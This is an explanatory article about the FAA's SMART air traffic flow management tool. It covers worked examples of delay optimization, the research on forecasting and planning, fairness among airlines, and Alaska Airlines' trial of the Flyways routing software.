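# SMART, the FAA's AI tool for planning air traffic, and its expansion across the United States

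## How US air traffic is managed, and what the FAA expanded in November 2026

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is software that forecasts congestion in US airspace and recommends changes to flight times and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using it on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three large airports around Washington, DC: Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International. On 10 November, the agency announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which control aircraft flying between airports. SMART uses 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company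 that won an $875 million FAA contract in June, makes the software. The FAA reports that the tool saved time and fuel in its first seven weeks.

SMART advises the people who plan air traffic. It does not tell pilots where to turn. Other people, using other equipment, keep aircraft from colliding.

### Control and flow management

Air traffic control means directing individual aircraft and keeping them safely apart. A controller, or a small team, watches one block of airspace, called a sector, and gives instructions to the pilots in it. The distance controllers must keep between aircraft, called separation, is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude. If two aircraft are converging, a controller must tell one of them to turn or climb immediately, however well the day's traffic was planned.

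Traffic flow managers plan further ahead and do not talk to pilots. Each sector has a capacity, which is the number of flights its controllers can handle in a given time. Each airport also has a capacity, which depends on its runways and the surrounding airspace, and FAA staff revise it as conditions change. Flow managers compare these capacities with the number of flights expected. When a sector or airport is going to have too many, they delay or reroute some of them, usually hours ahead.

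A controller's error can bring two aircraft too close together within a minute or so, while a flow manager's error keeps aircraft waiting on the ground unnecessarily or lets too many converge on one sector. Controllers in an overloaded sector can refuse more traffic, and neighboring controllers then put the oncoming aircraft into holding patterns. A tool that advises planners therefore carries less direct risk than an automated controller would, but it still carries some, because overloaded controllers are more likely to make mistakes.

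SMART is a flow management tool. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside the agency's existing systems, and states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The aviation magazine FLYING reported before the launch that SMART would focus at first on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

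### One flight, from schedule to landing

Take an imaginary evening flight from Miami to Reagan National. Months ahead, the airline publishes a departure time. It is thinking about passengers, crews and connections, and at most US airports nothing stops several airlines from choosing the same popular quarter of an hour. (Reagan National is one of the few where the FAA caps the number of flights per hour.)

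On the day of the flight, an FAA-certified dispatcher employed by the airline takes over. The dispatcher chooses the route and fuel load, files the flight plan, and shares legal responsibility for the flight with the captain. According to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), dispatchers at Alaska Airlines each use as many as five monitors to follow traffic, weather and high-altitude winds. Flyways, a program from the company behind SMART, combines this information and suggests routes, and the dispatcher picks one. In this example, the dispatcher for the Miami flight picks the usual route, north along the coast.

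Meanwhile, thunderstorms are forecast to cross northern Florida at about six. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationally, handles this. According to *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026), a study by IATA, the airlines' international trade body, the Command Center has final responsibility for restricting traffic flow. If the Miami flight has to leave 40 minutes late or fly around the storms, the Command Center gives the order, usually after a conference call with the airlines and the centers.

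The centers have traffic managers too. The Miami flight will cross the airspace of three centers (Miami, Jacksonville and Washington). The traffic managers in Jacksonville know their own sectors and who is on shift, and they can ask Miami to space northbound flights farther apart. They and traffic managers elsewhere also have a say over SMART. FAA specialists in Washington send its recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities concerned. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that local management at those facilities decides whether to implement them.

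Once the aircraft moves, controllers direct it. The tower in Miami clears it to taxi and take off. The climb is handled by a terminal radar approach control facility (TRACON), which manages arrivals and departures within roughly 30 to 50 nautical miles of a busy airport. Sector controllers at the three centers then hand the flight from one to the next up the coast. The TRACON for the Washington area brings it down, and the tower at Reagan National clears it to land. Any of these controllers may turn the flight off its planned path for reasons planners did not foresee, such as a storm cell that grew faster than forecast.

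In fiscal 2024, the FAA had 14,264 controllers and 313 control facilities, and contractors ran another 264 towers, according to the agency's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025).

### The tools planners already had

Flow managers still use the small set of tools they had before SMART. SMART changes how early they use them and what information they base those decisions on.

The ground stop, the bluntest of these measures, holds flights at their departure airports until conditions at the destination allow them to arrive. In fiscal 2024, the FAA ordered 1,439 ground stops, or nearly four a day, for the major airports it calls the Core 30. Most ground stops apply to a single airport, but the agency can also stop departures across a region or, rarely, the whole country.

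A ground delay program is gentler. It gives each flight heading for the constrained airport a later departure time, so that flights arrive at a rate the airport can accept. Say 50 flights are due in an hour, evenly spread, and low cloud has cut the airport to 30 landings an hour. Landing all 50 now takes 100 minutes, so the last flight arrives 40 minutes late and the average flight about 20. The program moves this waiting from the air, where planes burn fuel, to the gate, but does not reduce the delay. The FAA ran 765 such programs at the Core 30 airports in fiscal 2024.

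An airspace flow program applies the same method to an area of airspace. Planners draw an imaginary line beside a storm and give every flight whose planned route crosses it a departure time that gets it there when there is room. The FAA used 186 of these programs in fiscal 2024, and 145 of them were for the Jacksonville and Miami centers, so the imaginary Miami flight would be a likely candidate.

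A reroute is a change to a flight's planned path, made before or after departure. IATA notes that reroutes normally add miles and so require more fuel and labor.

Planners can also set the spacing between aircraft in a stream, a restriction called miles-in-trail. If the Jacksonville center asks for 20 miles between successive flights over a point, and the flights are traveling at 480 knots (eight nautical miles a minute), one aircraft passes every two and a half minutes, or 24 an hour. Controllers create the gaps by spacing out takeoffs, slowing aircraft or turning them slightly off course. A newer variant, metering, gives each aircraft a time to cross the point instead of a distance to keep.

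When all this falls short, aircraft circle. The FAA counted 30,021 cases of airborne holding in fiscal 2024.

It is hard to decide when to use any of these tools. If a storm is expected at six, a planner who acts at noon can rely on short delays and different routes, but passengers will have waited for nothing if the storm misses. By five, the planner would know much more about the storm but might have few options left except a ground stop. Better forecasts make this decision easier, though some uncertainty remains. A tool like SMART could therefore help, depending on how accurate its forecasts are as far ahead as planners need to act.

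### The systems behind the screens

The FAA has relied on the Traffic Flow Management System to forecast demand. The system gathers airline schedules, flight plans and aircraft positions, and uses them to project how many flights each airport and sector will receive over the coming hours. When the projection for a sector passes a preset threshold, the system alerts traffic managers, who decide whether the problem is real and what to do about it. They also use the system to set up ground delay programs and reroutes. According to its records, an average of 5,500 flights under instrument flight rules (the rules that airliners follow) were in the air at once during the busy hours of 25 July 2024, a peak day.

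Automated prediction of congestion predates SMART. The FAA says SMART combines more kinds of data, predicts further ahead, and gives recommendations as well as warnings.

Controllers work with different systems. En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) is the one at the centers. As the agency describes it in the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, it receives, processes and displays radar and flight data, models where aircraft are heading and helps controllers detect conflicts between them. It can track 1,900 aircraft at a time, and it runs on two identical channels so that no single failure brings it down. ERAM serves the 20 centers in the continental United States, and the FAA plans to extend it to Honolulu and Anchorage from 2027. (Those two bring the total to the 22 of the November announcement. Other counts, including some of the FAA's own, differ slightly in which facilities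 they include.)

Closer to airports, controllers use the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), which shows them aircraft climbing after takeoff and descending to land. The Volpe Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, counts 141 STARS sites in TRACONs and the towers that work with them.

A controller handling the Miami flight looks at an ERAM or STARS screen. If SMART stopped working, those screens would still show the aircraft, and planners would go back to the older tools.

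### How many flights, and why they run late

The FAA handled more than 17 million flights in 2025, its busiest year in more than 15 years, according to an FAA bulletin (2026). That is an average of over 46,500 a day, and the busiest day, 17 July, had 56,676. Many of the flights the FAA handles are not airline flights. About 6.4 million of the 16.2 million in fiscal 2024 were unscheduled.

Before SMART, roughly one in four domestic airline flights missed their schedule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) counts a flight as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes late. By that measure, 76.1% of flights were on time in the first half of 2026, down from 76.6% a year earlier, and only 73.1% were on time in June 2026. CBS News' *Summer air travel could be rough. Here's how travelers can prepare* cites a finding by the consumer group U.S. PIRG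 Education Fund that punctuality in 2025 was the worst since 2014, with one flight in 12 arriving at least an hour late.

The breakdown of why flights run late varies by source. Airlines report delays to the Department of Transportation under five causes: problems within the airline's control, extreme weather, security, "late-arriving aircraft" (the plane was late from its previous trip) and the "national aviation system", which includes heavy traffic, airport operations, air traffic control and less extreme weather. SkyRefund, a company that pursues passengers' compensation claims, analyzed the 93.7 million minutes of delay from the first nine months of 2025. Late-arriving aircraft accounted for 39.7% of that time, the airlines' own problems for 31.8% and the other three causes for 28.5%, according to Travel Agent Central's *U.S. Travelers Lost 1.5 Million Hours to Flight Delays in 2025*.

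The FAA separately counts delays of 15 minutes or more that the air traffic system imposes by holding an aircraft at the gate, on the taxiway or in the air. IATA found that these delays rose 59%, from 14.4 million minutes in 2015 to 22.9 million in 2025, while the number of scheduled passenger flights grew by only 4.9%. Over the whole period, the FAA attributed 75% of the minutes to weather and 13% to volume (more flights than a runway or sector could take even in its best configuration). Runway closures and changes accounted for 7%, equipment failures for 1%, and other causes, including short staffing, for 5%. IATA has an interest in the subject because its members bear most of the cost of delays and want the FAA to do better, but the delay figures come from the FAA's own records.

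The two counts cover different flights, so the comparison is rough, but the FAA's total for all of 2025 is less than a quarter of what the airlines reported for nine months of that year. Even perfect flow management would not directly prevent most of the delays that passengers see. It might prevent a good deal more indirectly, because delays carry over to later flights. An aircraft delayed for an hour in Newark in the morning is recorded as a "late-arriving aircraft" in Denver at midday, and possibly at another airport that evening, and that label does not show where the delay began.

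How much delay a storm causes depends partly on how well planners use the airspace that stays open around it, so IATA seems only half right to set weather aside as outside anyone's control. SMART is meant for this kind of problem. Better planning could reduce some of that 75%, but these figures don't show how much.

### The FAA's statement of the problem

The FAA's case for SMART is mainly about information, rather than runways or staff. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), its June announcement of the contract, the agency wrote that data such as weather and airport capacity sit in different systems, so controllers often have to work across numerous screens and spreadsheets. (The description fits traffic managers better than controllers.) The FAA conceded that it has limited ability to predict what will happen with a given number of flights at given times when a storm arrives or a runway closes. It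 said that it reacts to such constraints instead of predicting them, and that it leaves large amounts of usable airspace empty.

According to the fact sheet, airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines, and conflicts between their plans may not show until flights are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. In the Miami example, the dispatcher may have chosen the coastal route using the airline's own forecast, while the Command Center was using another forecast and preparing to restrict that route. Moving a departure by five minutes the day before costs almost nothing, but resolving the conflict once the aircraft is on the taxiway burns fuel, causes missed connections and sometimes makes a crew run out of legal duty hours.

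The FAA combines schedules, weather and capacity in a single view that it shares with the airlines and updates through the day, so that the agency and the airlines can agree on routes and times before departure. The agency's stated goal is "zero delays at the start of the day".

This account is plausible for part of the problem, since it fits delays from volume well and some of the delay from weather. But neither the announcement nor the fact sheet gives a figure for how many minutes of delay come from mismatched or scattered data. In the June announcement, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford also said that the agency's staff "knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts" every day. If they already know about the conflicts, lack of information is not the whole difficulty. Even when everyone sees the same data, someone still has to decide who gives up a popular departure time.

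The diagnosis fits other causes of delay less well. On the day of the launch, Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that critics doubted the program would solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. Staffing is probably one of those problems. IATA attributes 34% of all non-weather delay minutes between 1 October and 12 November 2025 to short staffing, during a period when a government shutdown left many controllers unpaid for weeks. SMART takes staffing levels as an input, so planners can use it to route flights around a short-staffed sector, but the sectors that take the extra traffic still need controllers.

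## A worked example: fitting flights into an overloaded sector

The simplest version of the planning problem has one sector, three 15-minute periods and one storm. The imaginary example below uses this version to show the general method of traffic flow management. SMART's own algorithm may work differently, and outsiders can describe only what the FAA and Air Space Intelligence have published about it.

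### Fourteen flights, ten places

The evening flight from Miami to Reagan National is due to enter a sector of the Jacksonville center just after six, along with 13 other flights in the same quarter hour. The sector's controllers could handle all 14 in clear weather, but a storm should cover part of the sector. With less room to turn aircraft, they can take only ten flights per quarter hour. Eight more flights are due between 6:15 and 6:30, and six between 6:30 and 6:45.

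The crudest remedy is to hold flights on the ground. Four of the first 14 take off 15 minutes late, so they enter the sector in the quarter hour that starts at 6:15. That period now has 12 flights, two too many, so two of them move to the one starting at 6:30, which has room. The six 15-minute delays total 90 minutes.

Alternatively, the planner can send two of the first 14 flights around the sector, which adds six minutes to each. Only two flights then need to be held, and they fit exactly into the gap at 6:15. The total is 42 minutes, with 12 minutes of extra flying and 30 minutes of waiting.

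| Quarter hour starting | Flights forecast | After holding only | After rerouting two and holding two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 6:15 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 6:30 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Total cost | – | 90 minutes | 42 minutes |

Rerouting all four flights would add only 24 minutes, but in this example the neighboring sector has room for just two more. A planner who looked only at the first sector would reroute all four and overload the neighboring one. Real planners often face the same limit, because flights avoiding a storm tend to need the same route around it.

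The 42-minute total also counts air and ground delay equally, although a minute in the air burns far more fuel than a minute at the gate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, weight airborne delay at three times ground delay. With that weighting, the reroute plan is equivalent to 66 minutes of ground delay, which is still less than 90. It would lose this advantage if each detour took more than ten minutes.

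The limit of ten is also a simplification, because ten jets following one another at the same altitude are much easier to handle than ten climbing and descending across each other's paths. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026), from a project that includes the British air traffic control company NATS, therefore forecasts how many relevant pairs of aircraft a sector will contain, rather than how many aircraft.

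Sometimes planners can raise the limit itself by splitting a sector between two controllers. In a small example from *ASPaeroFlow* (2026), splitting one of three sectors raises the network's combined capacity from five aircraft to six. This requires another controller, which a short-staffed center may not have.

### If the storm misses

Now suppose that the storm passes well to the east. The sector could have taken all 14 flights, and the 42 minutes were wasted.

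By half past five most of the 14 flights are in the air, so a planner who waited for a better forecast might have no option left except holding patterns. Matthews, Veillette and colleagues (2017), in *Translating Convective Weather Forecasts into Strategic Traffic Management Decision Aids*, explain that managers have to assign ground delays and planned reroutes before flights depart, so they may need to decide several hours ahead. Airlines also need that time to load fuel and adjust their schedules. The researchers argue that no weather forecast is precise enough that far ahead to give the capacity of a single sector. Planners working hours ahead therefore usually deal with broad flows of traffic, so this example is simpler than the real job.

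Storm forecasts quickly become less useful the further ahead they look. *IMPA-Net* (2026) compares eight models that predict severe storms between 6 and 120 minutes ahead, and all eight got steadily worse over that range. The best deep learning model's detection rate fell from about 35% at 6 minutes to about 2% at 120 minutes. Scores of this kind give little credit to a forecast that puts the right storm a few miles from its true position, although a planner might still find that forecast useful. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) reports more encouraging results for its model, StormScope, which beat the leading operational weather model over the United States in the first hours, though the advantage had faded by three hours. Three hours is enough warning to hold a flight in Miami, but a flight from Seattle to Florida would already be in the air.

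Since some uncertainty will always remain, it helps to have a forecast in the form of a probability. Say that if the planner does nothing and the storm arrives, all 90 minutes of waiting happen in the air, at triple cost. The planner also has a middle course, which is to reroute two flights now and hold nobody. If the storm then arrives, two aircraft circle for 15 minutes each. In ground-minute equivalents, the costs are:

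| Plan | Storm hits | Storm misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 270 | 0 |
| Reroute two, hold nobody | 126 | 36 |
| Reroute two and hold two | 66 | 66 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected cost of each plan. Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost if the chance of the storm is below 20%, the full plan if it is above one in three, and the middle course if it is in between. At 25%, for example, the middle course has an expected cost of 58.5, against 67.5 for doing nothing and 66 for the full plan. A planner who hears only "storm" or "no storm" would never choose the middle course, because it is never the best plan once the outcome is known.

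Lowering the cost of airborne delay would change only the upper figure. If a minute of delay in the air cost twice as much as a minute on the ground, instead of three times as much, the full plan would be cheapest only when the chance of the storm was above 50%. The lower figure would stay at 20%, because all the delay from either doing nothing or taking the middle course happens in the air.

The planner can also change the plan later, for example by holding two flights at first and releasing them if the storm turns. *Using Stochastic, Dynamic Weather-Impact Models in Strategic Traffic* describes a more organized version called flow contingency management. Planners prepare several plans in advance, because often no single plan deals acceptably with every way the weather might develop.

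### The general form

Real planners have thousands of flights and many sectors, so they need a general statement of the problem. Researchers first worked on delays for a single congested airport, then for several at once. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson extended the problem in 1998 to include the airspace between airports. Their model is the classic one, and *Air Traffic Flow Management* (2008) reproduces its notation.

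The model is an optimization problem with a set of choices, a cost to minimize and limits that every plan must meet. It divides time into equal periods, such as quarter hours, and gives each flight a fixed route through a list of sectors. Airports count as sectors. The choices are yes-or-no variables. The variable $w^j_{f,t}$ equals 1 if flight $f$ has reached sector $j$ by time $t$, and 0 if it has not. For a given flight and sector, the variable switches from 0 to 1 when the flight arrives, so the values of all the variables determine the whole timetable.

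The cost is the total price of delay:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_f \left( c^f_g \, g_f + c^f_a \, a_f \right)$$

Here $g_f$ is the time that flight $f$ waits on the ground and $a_f$ is the extra time it spends in the air. The two $c$ terms are the costs of one period of ground delay and one period of air delay. They have the subscript $f$ because the costs vary by flight. Delaying a full jet with many connecting passengers, for example, can cost more than delaying a half-empty one.

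Three limits apply in every period $t$:

$$\text{departures from airport } k: \quad \sum_{f \text{ from } k} \left( w^k_{f,t} - w^k_{f,t-1} \right) \le D_k(t)$$

$$\text{arrivals at airport } k: \quad \sum_{f \text{ to } k} \left( w^k_{f,t} - w^k_{f,t-1} \right) \le A_k(t)$$

$$\text{flights in sector } j: \quad \sum_{f \text{ through } j} \left( w^j_{f,t} - w^{j'}_{f,t} \right) \le S_j(t)$$

In the first two lines, the difference in brackets is 1 only in the period when the flight takes off or lands, so the sum counts takeoffs or landings. In the third line, $j'$ is the next sector on the flight's route. The difference is 1 from when the flight enters sector $j$ until it enters $j'$, so the sum counts the aircraft in sector $j$. The right-hand sides are the capacities, which can change from one period to the next, for example when a storm arrives.

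Other constraints keep the timetable physically possible. A flight must spend a minimum time in each sector before it enters the next, and it cannot leave before its scheduled departure. If the same aircraft flies two trips in a row, the second cannot start until the first has landed and the crew has turned the aircraft around. This last rule lets the model account for how an hour's delay in Newark can make a later flight from Denver late.

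The Jacksonville example differs from the model in two ways. It counts flights entering the sector per quarter hour, while the model counts flights inside it at a given time. According to *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026), the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, expresses declared capacity in entries, while EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, monitors both measures. More importantly, the example allows rerouting, while the 1998 model takes routes as given, so the model could find the 90-minute plan but not the 42-minute one. Bertsimas and other colleagues added rerouting in 2011.

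### Why the national problem is hard to solve

In one sector, a planner has 1,001 ways to choose which four of 14 flights to hold. Ten such sectors would give about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and the choices are not independent, because the same flight may cross several of them. If each of the FAA's roughly 46,500 daily flights crossed ten sectors and could enter each one in any of eight 15-minute periods, the model would have 3.7 million yes-or-no variables.

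Solvers avoid trying every combination by discarding huge groups of plans at once, after proving that none of them can beat the best plan found so far. Bertsimas and Stock Patterson wrote the constraints in a form that makes this pruning efficient. But they also proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly in every case.

*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) tests a method in which the researcher writes rules and a general-purpose solver searches for a plan that satisfies them. With rerouting as the only available measure, the smallest test cases took about seven seconds. Solving times rose steeply as the cases grew, and the solver reached its 30-minute limit on the larger ones. *ASPaeroFlow* addresses the same joint problem by breaking it into smaller pieces, a method called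 decomposition. This is usually faster, but the combined solutions may not form the best overall plan.

Speed matters because weather forecasts keep changing. A plan that takes two hours to compute relies on a two-hour-old forecast, and most of StormScope's advantage would be gone by then. So a good plan computed in five minutes may well be more useful than the best plan finished at the end of the afternoon.

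### What machine learning adds

The optimization needs predictions of demand, capacity and flight times. Most machine learning research in this field is about making those predictions, and a smaller part is about proposing the plans.

In *A Predictive Services Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025), Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues at Boeing and elsewhere predicted demand, meaning the number of aircraft in each of 1,534 US sectors in each quarter hour. They trained a separate model for each sector on 172 days of traffic from 2018, using only the date, the time and basic weather data such as wind and temperature as inputs. Accuracy was high for the quietest sectors, where a model can do well by always guessing zero, and for the busiest, which provide plenty of examples. It was lowest for sectors with roughly 100 to 200 flights a day. The test was probably somewhat too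 easy, because the researchers split their data at random, so a model could be trained on one quarter hour and tested on an adjacent one.

Flight times are uncertain too. The Miami flight might reach the Jacksonville sector at 6:05 or at 6:20, which fall in different quarter hours. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) presents a model that predicts when each aircraft approaching an airport will land and how uncertain each prediction is. In one case, a Korean Air flight left its arrival route instead of following the aircraft ahead. The model then predicted much later landings for the aircraft behind, and its uncertainty grew most for those still far from the airport.

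Capacity is harder to learn, because nobody records it. An airport that landed 20 aircraft in an hour may have had room for 40. Wu and colleagues therefore picked out periods when an airport was clearly struggling to keep up with traffic, for example when flights averaged 15 minutes late, and treated the traffic in those periods as the capacity. They then trained models for 30 large US airports to predict a range for capacity up to 12 hours ahead. The range was supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but for most airports it did so only 45% to 75% of the time. For arrivals at the three Washington airports where SMART began, the figures were 58% at Reagan National, 71% at Dulles and 67% at Baltimore/Washington.

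That kind of overconfidence would mislead the Jacksonville planner, whose choice depends on whether the chance of a storm is nearer 15% or 35%. Even so, imperfect probabilities can be better than none. Wu and colleagues fed their forecasts into a ground-delay model for six days in 2019, chosen because the forecasts had badly overestimated capacity, and simulated what would happen if capacity fell 10% to 50% short of the prediction. Plans that used the probabilities cost 40% to 46% less than a plan based on a single forecast. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the single forecast was the most optimistic one available, and a sensible planner would not assume the best case on a stormy day. The researchers also tried distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst probabilities reasonably close to the forecast. It reduced costs very little compared with trusting the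 predicted probabilities when capacity fell 10% short, and by up to 15.6% when it fell 50% short.

Matthews and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, measured capacity in storms differently. They drew possible routes through a region and scored each one from 1 (passable) to 0 (blocked), with 0.8 and 0.5 for cases in between. The average score is the region's "permeability". If half the routes are clear, a quarter score 0.5 and a quarter are blocked, permeability is about 63%. On 139 days of summer traffic between Cleveland and New York, fewer aircraft got through when permeability was lower. A machine learning model then combined four weather forecasts to predict permeability up to 12 hours ahead, with a range of uncertainty. Several US facilities evaluated the tool in real time between 2014 and 2016.

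One of those days shows why historical data can mislead a model. On 13 June 2014 the storms moved out of the region and its permeability recovered, but traffic kept falling, to 11 aircraft an hour. The storms had reached New York, and ground stops there were holding the flights that would have used the open airspace. A model trained on traffic alone might have treated the region as still blocked.

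The most ambitious work, *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proposes plans. It adapts the search method behind AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The program picks an overloaded block of airspace, usually one of the worst, and tests several restrictions on the traffic flows through it. It simulates the delays each restriction would cause, recalculates traffic everywhere and looks for the next overload. After many trials, it keeps the sequence of restrictions that worked best. Flow managers already think in terms of these restrictions, so they could check the program's proposals or steer its search.

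The researchers tested it on seven summer days of European traffic from 2023, with 22,429 to 24,833 flights each. The score gave ten points for each excess flight removed from an overloaded block and took off one point per minute of delay. Hoang and colleagues compared the program with simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to individual flights and gradually becomes pickier about which changes to keep. The new program scored 41% to 99% higher, depending on the day. On 3 August the results were:

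| | Regulation Zero 2 | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Excess flights removed | 1,481 | 564 |
| Minutes of delay | 8,889 | 1,832 |
| Flights delayed | 258 | 445 |
| Score | 5,921 | 3,808 |

The new program removed far more overload, but it added about six minutes of delay for each excess flight it removed, compared with just over three for simulated annealing. The scoring counts each excess flight as equal to ten minutes of delay. If it counted each one as less than about 7.7 minutes, the simulated annealing plan for that day would score higher. The tests used planned flights and assumed that every restriction had exactly the predicted effect, so they don't show how well either method works when a storm doesn't arrive as forecast. A run took two hours or more, which suits planning a day ahead better than planning six hours ahead.

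The same tests included a naive strategy, capping traffic at the stated capacity wherever there was an overload, which made matters worse on all seven days. On 3 August it imposed 64,294 minutes of delay and added 7,844 excess flights, because the flights it held back then reached other places that were already full. The Jacksonville example shows a similar effect on a small scale, where holding four flights overloads the next quarter hour.

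### Who waits

The first Jacksonville plan has a total delay of 90 minutes whichever flights wait, but the airlines care very much which ones do. The planner could delay six flights by 15 minutes each, or it could delay two flights twice, for a total of 30 minutes each, and two others by 15 minutes each. A program that minimizes only total delay would rank these options equally.

The FAA settles this with a rule called ration by schedule. When the Command Center sets up a ground delay program or an airspace flow program, it specifies the flights affected, the hours and the rate. The Traffic Flow Management System then assigns places in the order in which the flights were originally scheduled. In the example, the first ten flights keep their times, the other four move to 6:15, and the last two of the 6:15 group move to 6:30, so six flights wait 15 minutes each.

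The FAA traditionally interpreted fairness as first come, first served, according to *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003). If the order follows the latest estimated times, an airline that reports a delay loses its place in line, so airlines have a reason not to report delays. Basing the order on the original schedule removes that reason. An airline can also swap its own flights between the places it holds, for example to put the one with the most connecting passengers first.

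The rule can be unfair to some airlines. Some flights are exempt from a ground delay program, such as those already in the air when it starts, and the remaining flights take on the exempt flights' share of the delay. An airline with many short flights can get extra delay this way day after day. Vossen and colleagues call this exemption bias and propose a method to reduce it.

When a computer plans for many sectors at once, the conflict between minimizing total delay and sharing it among airlines can become sharper. Imagine two neighboring sectors, each two flights over its limit. One airline has two flights that cross both sectors, while every other flight crosses only one. Holding those two flights for 15 minutes each brings both sectors within their limits, with a total delay of 30 minutes. Sharing the delay would mean holding one of them plus another airline's flight in each sector, for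 a total of 45 minutes. The plan with the least total delay therefore puts all of it on one airline. The same airline may well be delayed again the next day, because its hub's location keeps sending its flights through both sectors.

The European tests show a similar tension between delaying fewer flights and keeping each delay short. On 3 August, Regulation Zero 2 delayed 258 flights by an average of 34 minutes, while simulated annealing delayed 445 by an average of four minutes. Hoang and colleagues consider neither pattern better in itself, but suggest that spreading the delay more widely may be preferable where fairness between control centers is a main concern.

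Changing timetables in advance raises the same issue. Dartmouth's *New scheduling model puts airlines equal plane while easing congestion* (2018) describes research on schedules at busy airports. The research found that existing proposals to reduce congestion ignored the effect on individual airlines and could help some at the expense of others, so the researchers built fairness between airlines into the calculation. In the model above, that could mean adding a penalty for uneven delay. Someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. To spread the delay in the two-sector example, it would have to outweigh 15 extra minutes of waiting.

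## Air Space Intelligence: from airline software to an $875 million FAA contract

Air Space Intelligence (ASI) began with software for airlines planning their own flights, an easier problem than managing traffic for every airline because it doesn't involve deciding which competitor waits. The company developed Flyways, its route-planning software, with Alaska Airlines, whose dispatchers tried it for six months in 2020 and adopted it in March 2021. In 2026, ASI won the FAA contract over two much larger companies, and its chief executive said that airlines had already proved the technology.

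### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Alaska's dispatchers used to build one flight plan at a time, with information from as many as eight sources, according to Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways*. Flyways shows weather, turbulence, restricted airspace and traffic on a single map, along with how they are likely to change. For a flight from Seattle to New York, it can give the dispatcher a route that goes around a storm over Minnesota and then joins the arrival stream that should be least crowded.

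When the program finds a route it rates as better than the planned one, the dispatcher accepts or declines it. Dispatchers who decline are asked why, and their answers help improve the program's predictions, according to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*. If the dispatcher accepts, the airline still has to submit the route to the FAA for approval.

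Alaska's Pasha Saleh said in Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* that many of these routes had never existed before and that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise one. Alaska now operates about 1,500 flights on a typical day, so designing all those routes by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 750 hours a day.

In the trial, Flyways found a way to save miles and fuel on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to FLYING Magazine's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*. That means roughly one mainline flight in five took a route from the software. The refusals are reassuring because they show that dispatchers weren't approving every recommendation. But they also mean that experienced dispatchers turned down about two in three, either because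 they preferred their own plan or because they didn't think the change was worth making.

Dispatchers were skeptical at first. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, told OPB that it took a while to convince them that Flyways would aid their decisions and not "run rogue". Their attitude changed fairly quickly once they saw results on their own flights. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, has also described how difficult the change was for people who had worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years and now had to base decisions on a prediction.

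### Minutes and gallons

Alaska reported that routes from Flyways were on average 5.3 minutes faster than routes made by people, and that the trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel. These figures are reasonably consistent. A Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour, so flying 5.3 minutes less saves about 70 gallons. At that rate, saving 480,000 gallons would take about 6,800 flights, or 37 a day for six months. This fits with Fortune (2021), which reported that the trial covered a small fraction of the airline's normal schedule.

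The airline produced these numbers itself. An aircraft can't fly both the old route and the new one, so one side of every comparison is an estimate. The average also comes from suggestions that dispatchers accepted, presumably the more promising ones. If the 5.3 minutes applies to the accepted routes, and a fifth of mainline flights used them, the average saving across all mainline flights was about one minute.

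Alaska ran the trial in 2020, when the pandemic had greatly reduced air traffic. There was less congestion to avoid, and controllers could probably approve direct routes more often. The trial was therefore a decent test of whether software can find a shorter path through wind and weather, but it gave little evidence of whether software can predict congestion, which is the job the FAA has now given ASI.

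Alaska Airlines' fuel savings grew only a little after the trial, though an executive had told Fortune that they would grow as flights returned and more dispatchers used the program. The trial saved fuel at a rate of 960,000 gallons a year. In 2024, the airline put the previous year's saving at more than 1.2 million gallons, and in August 2026 OPB reported roughly a million a year. Even the highest of these figures is about 0.16% of the 750 million gallons the airline burned each year before the pandemic.

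Alaska also reported in 2024 that Flyways cut fuel use by 3% to 5% on flights longer than four hours. That range probably describes only the long flights that took a new route, because it can't apply to all of them. At 4%, a saving of 1.2 million gallons comes from flights that burn a total of 30 million gallons, which is only about 4% of the airline's pre-pandemic fuel use.

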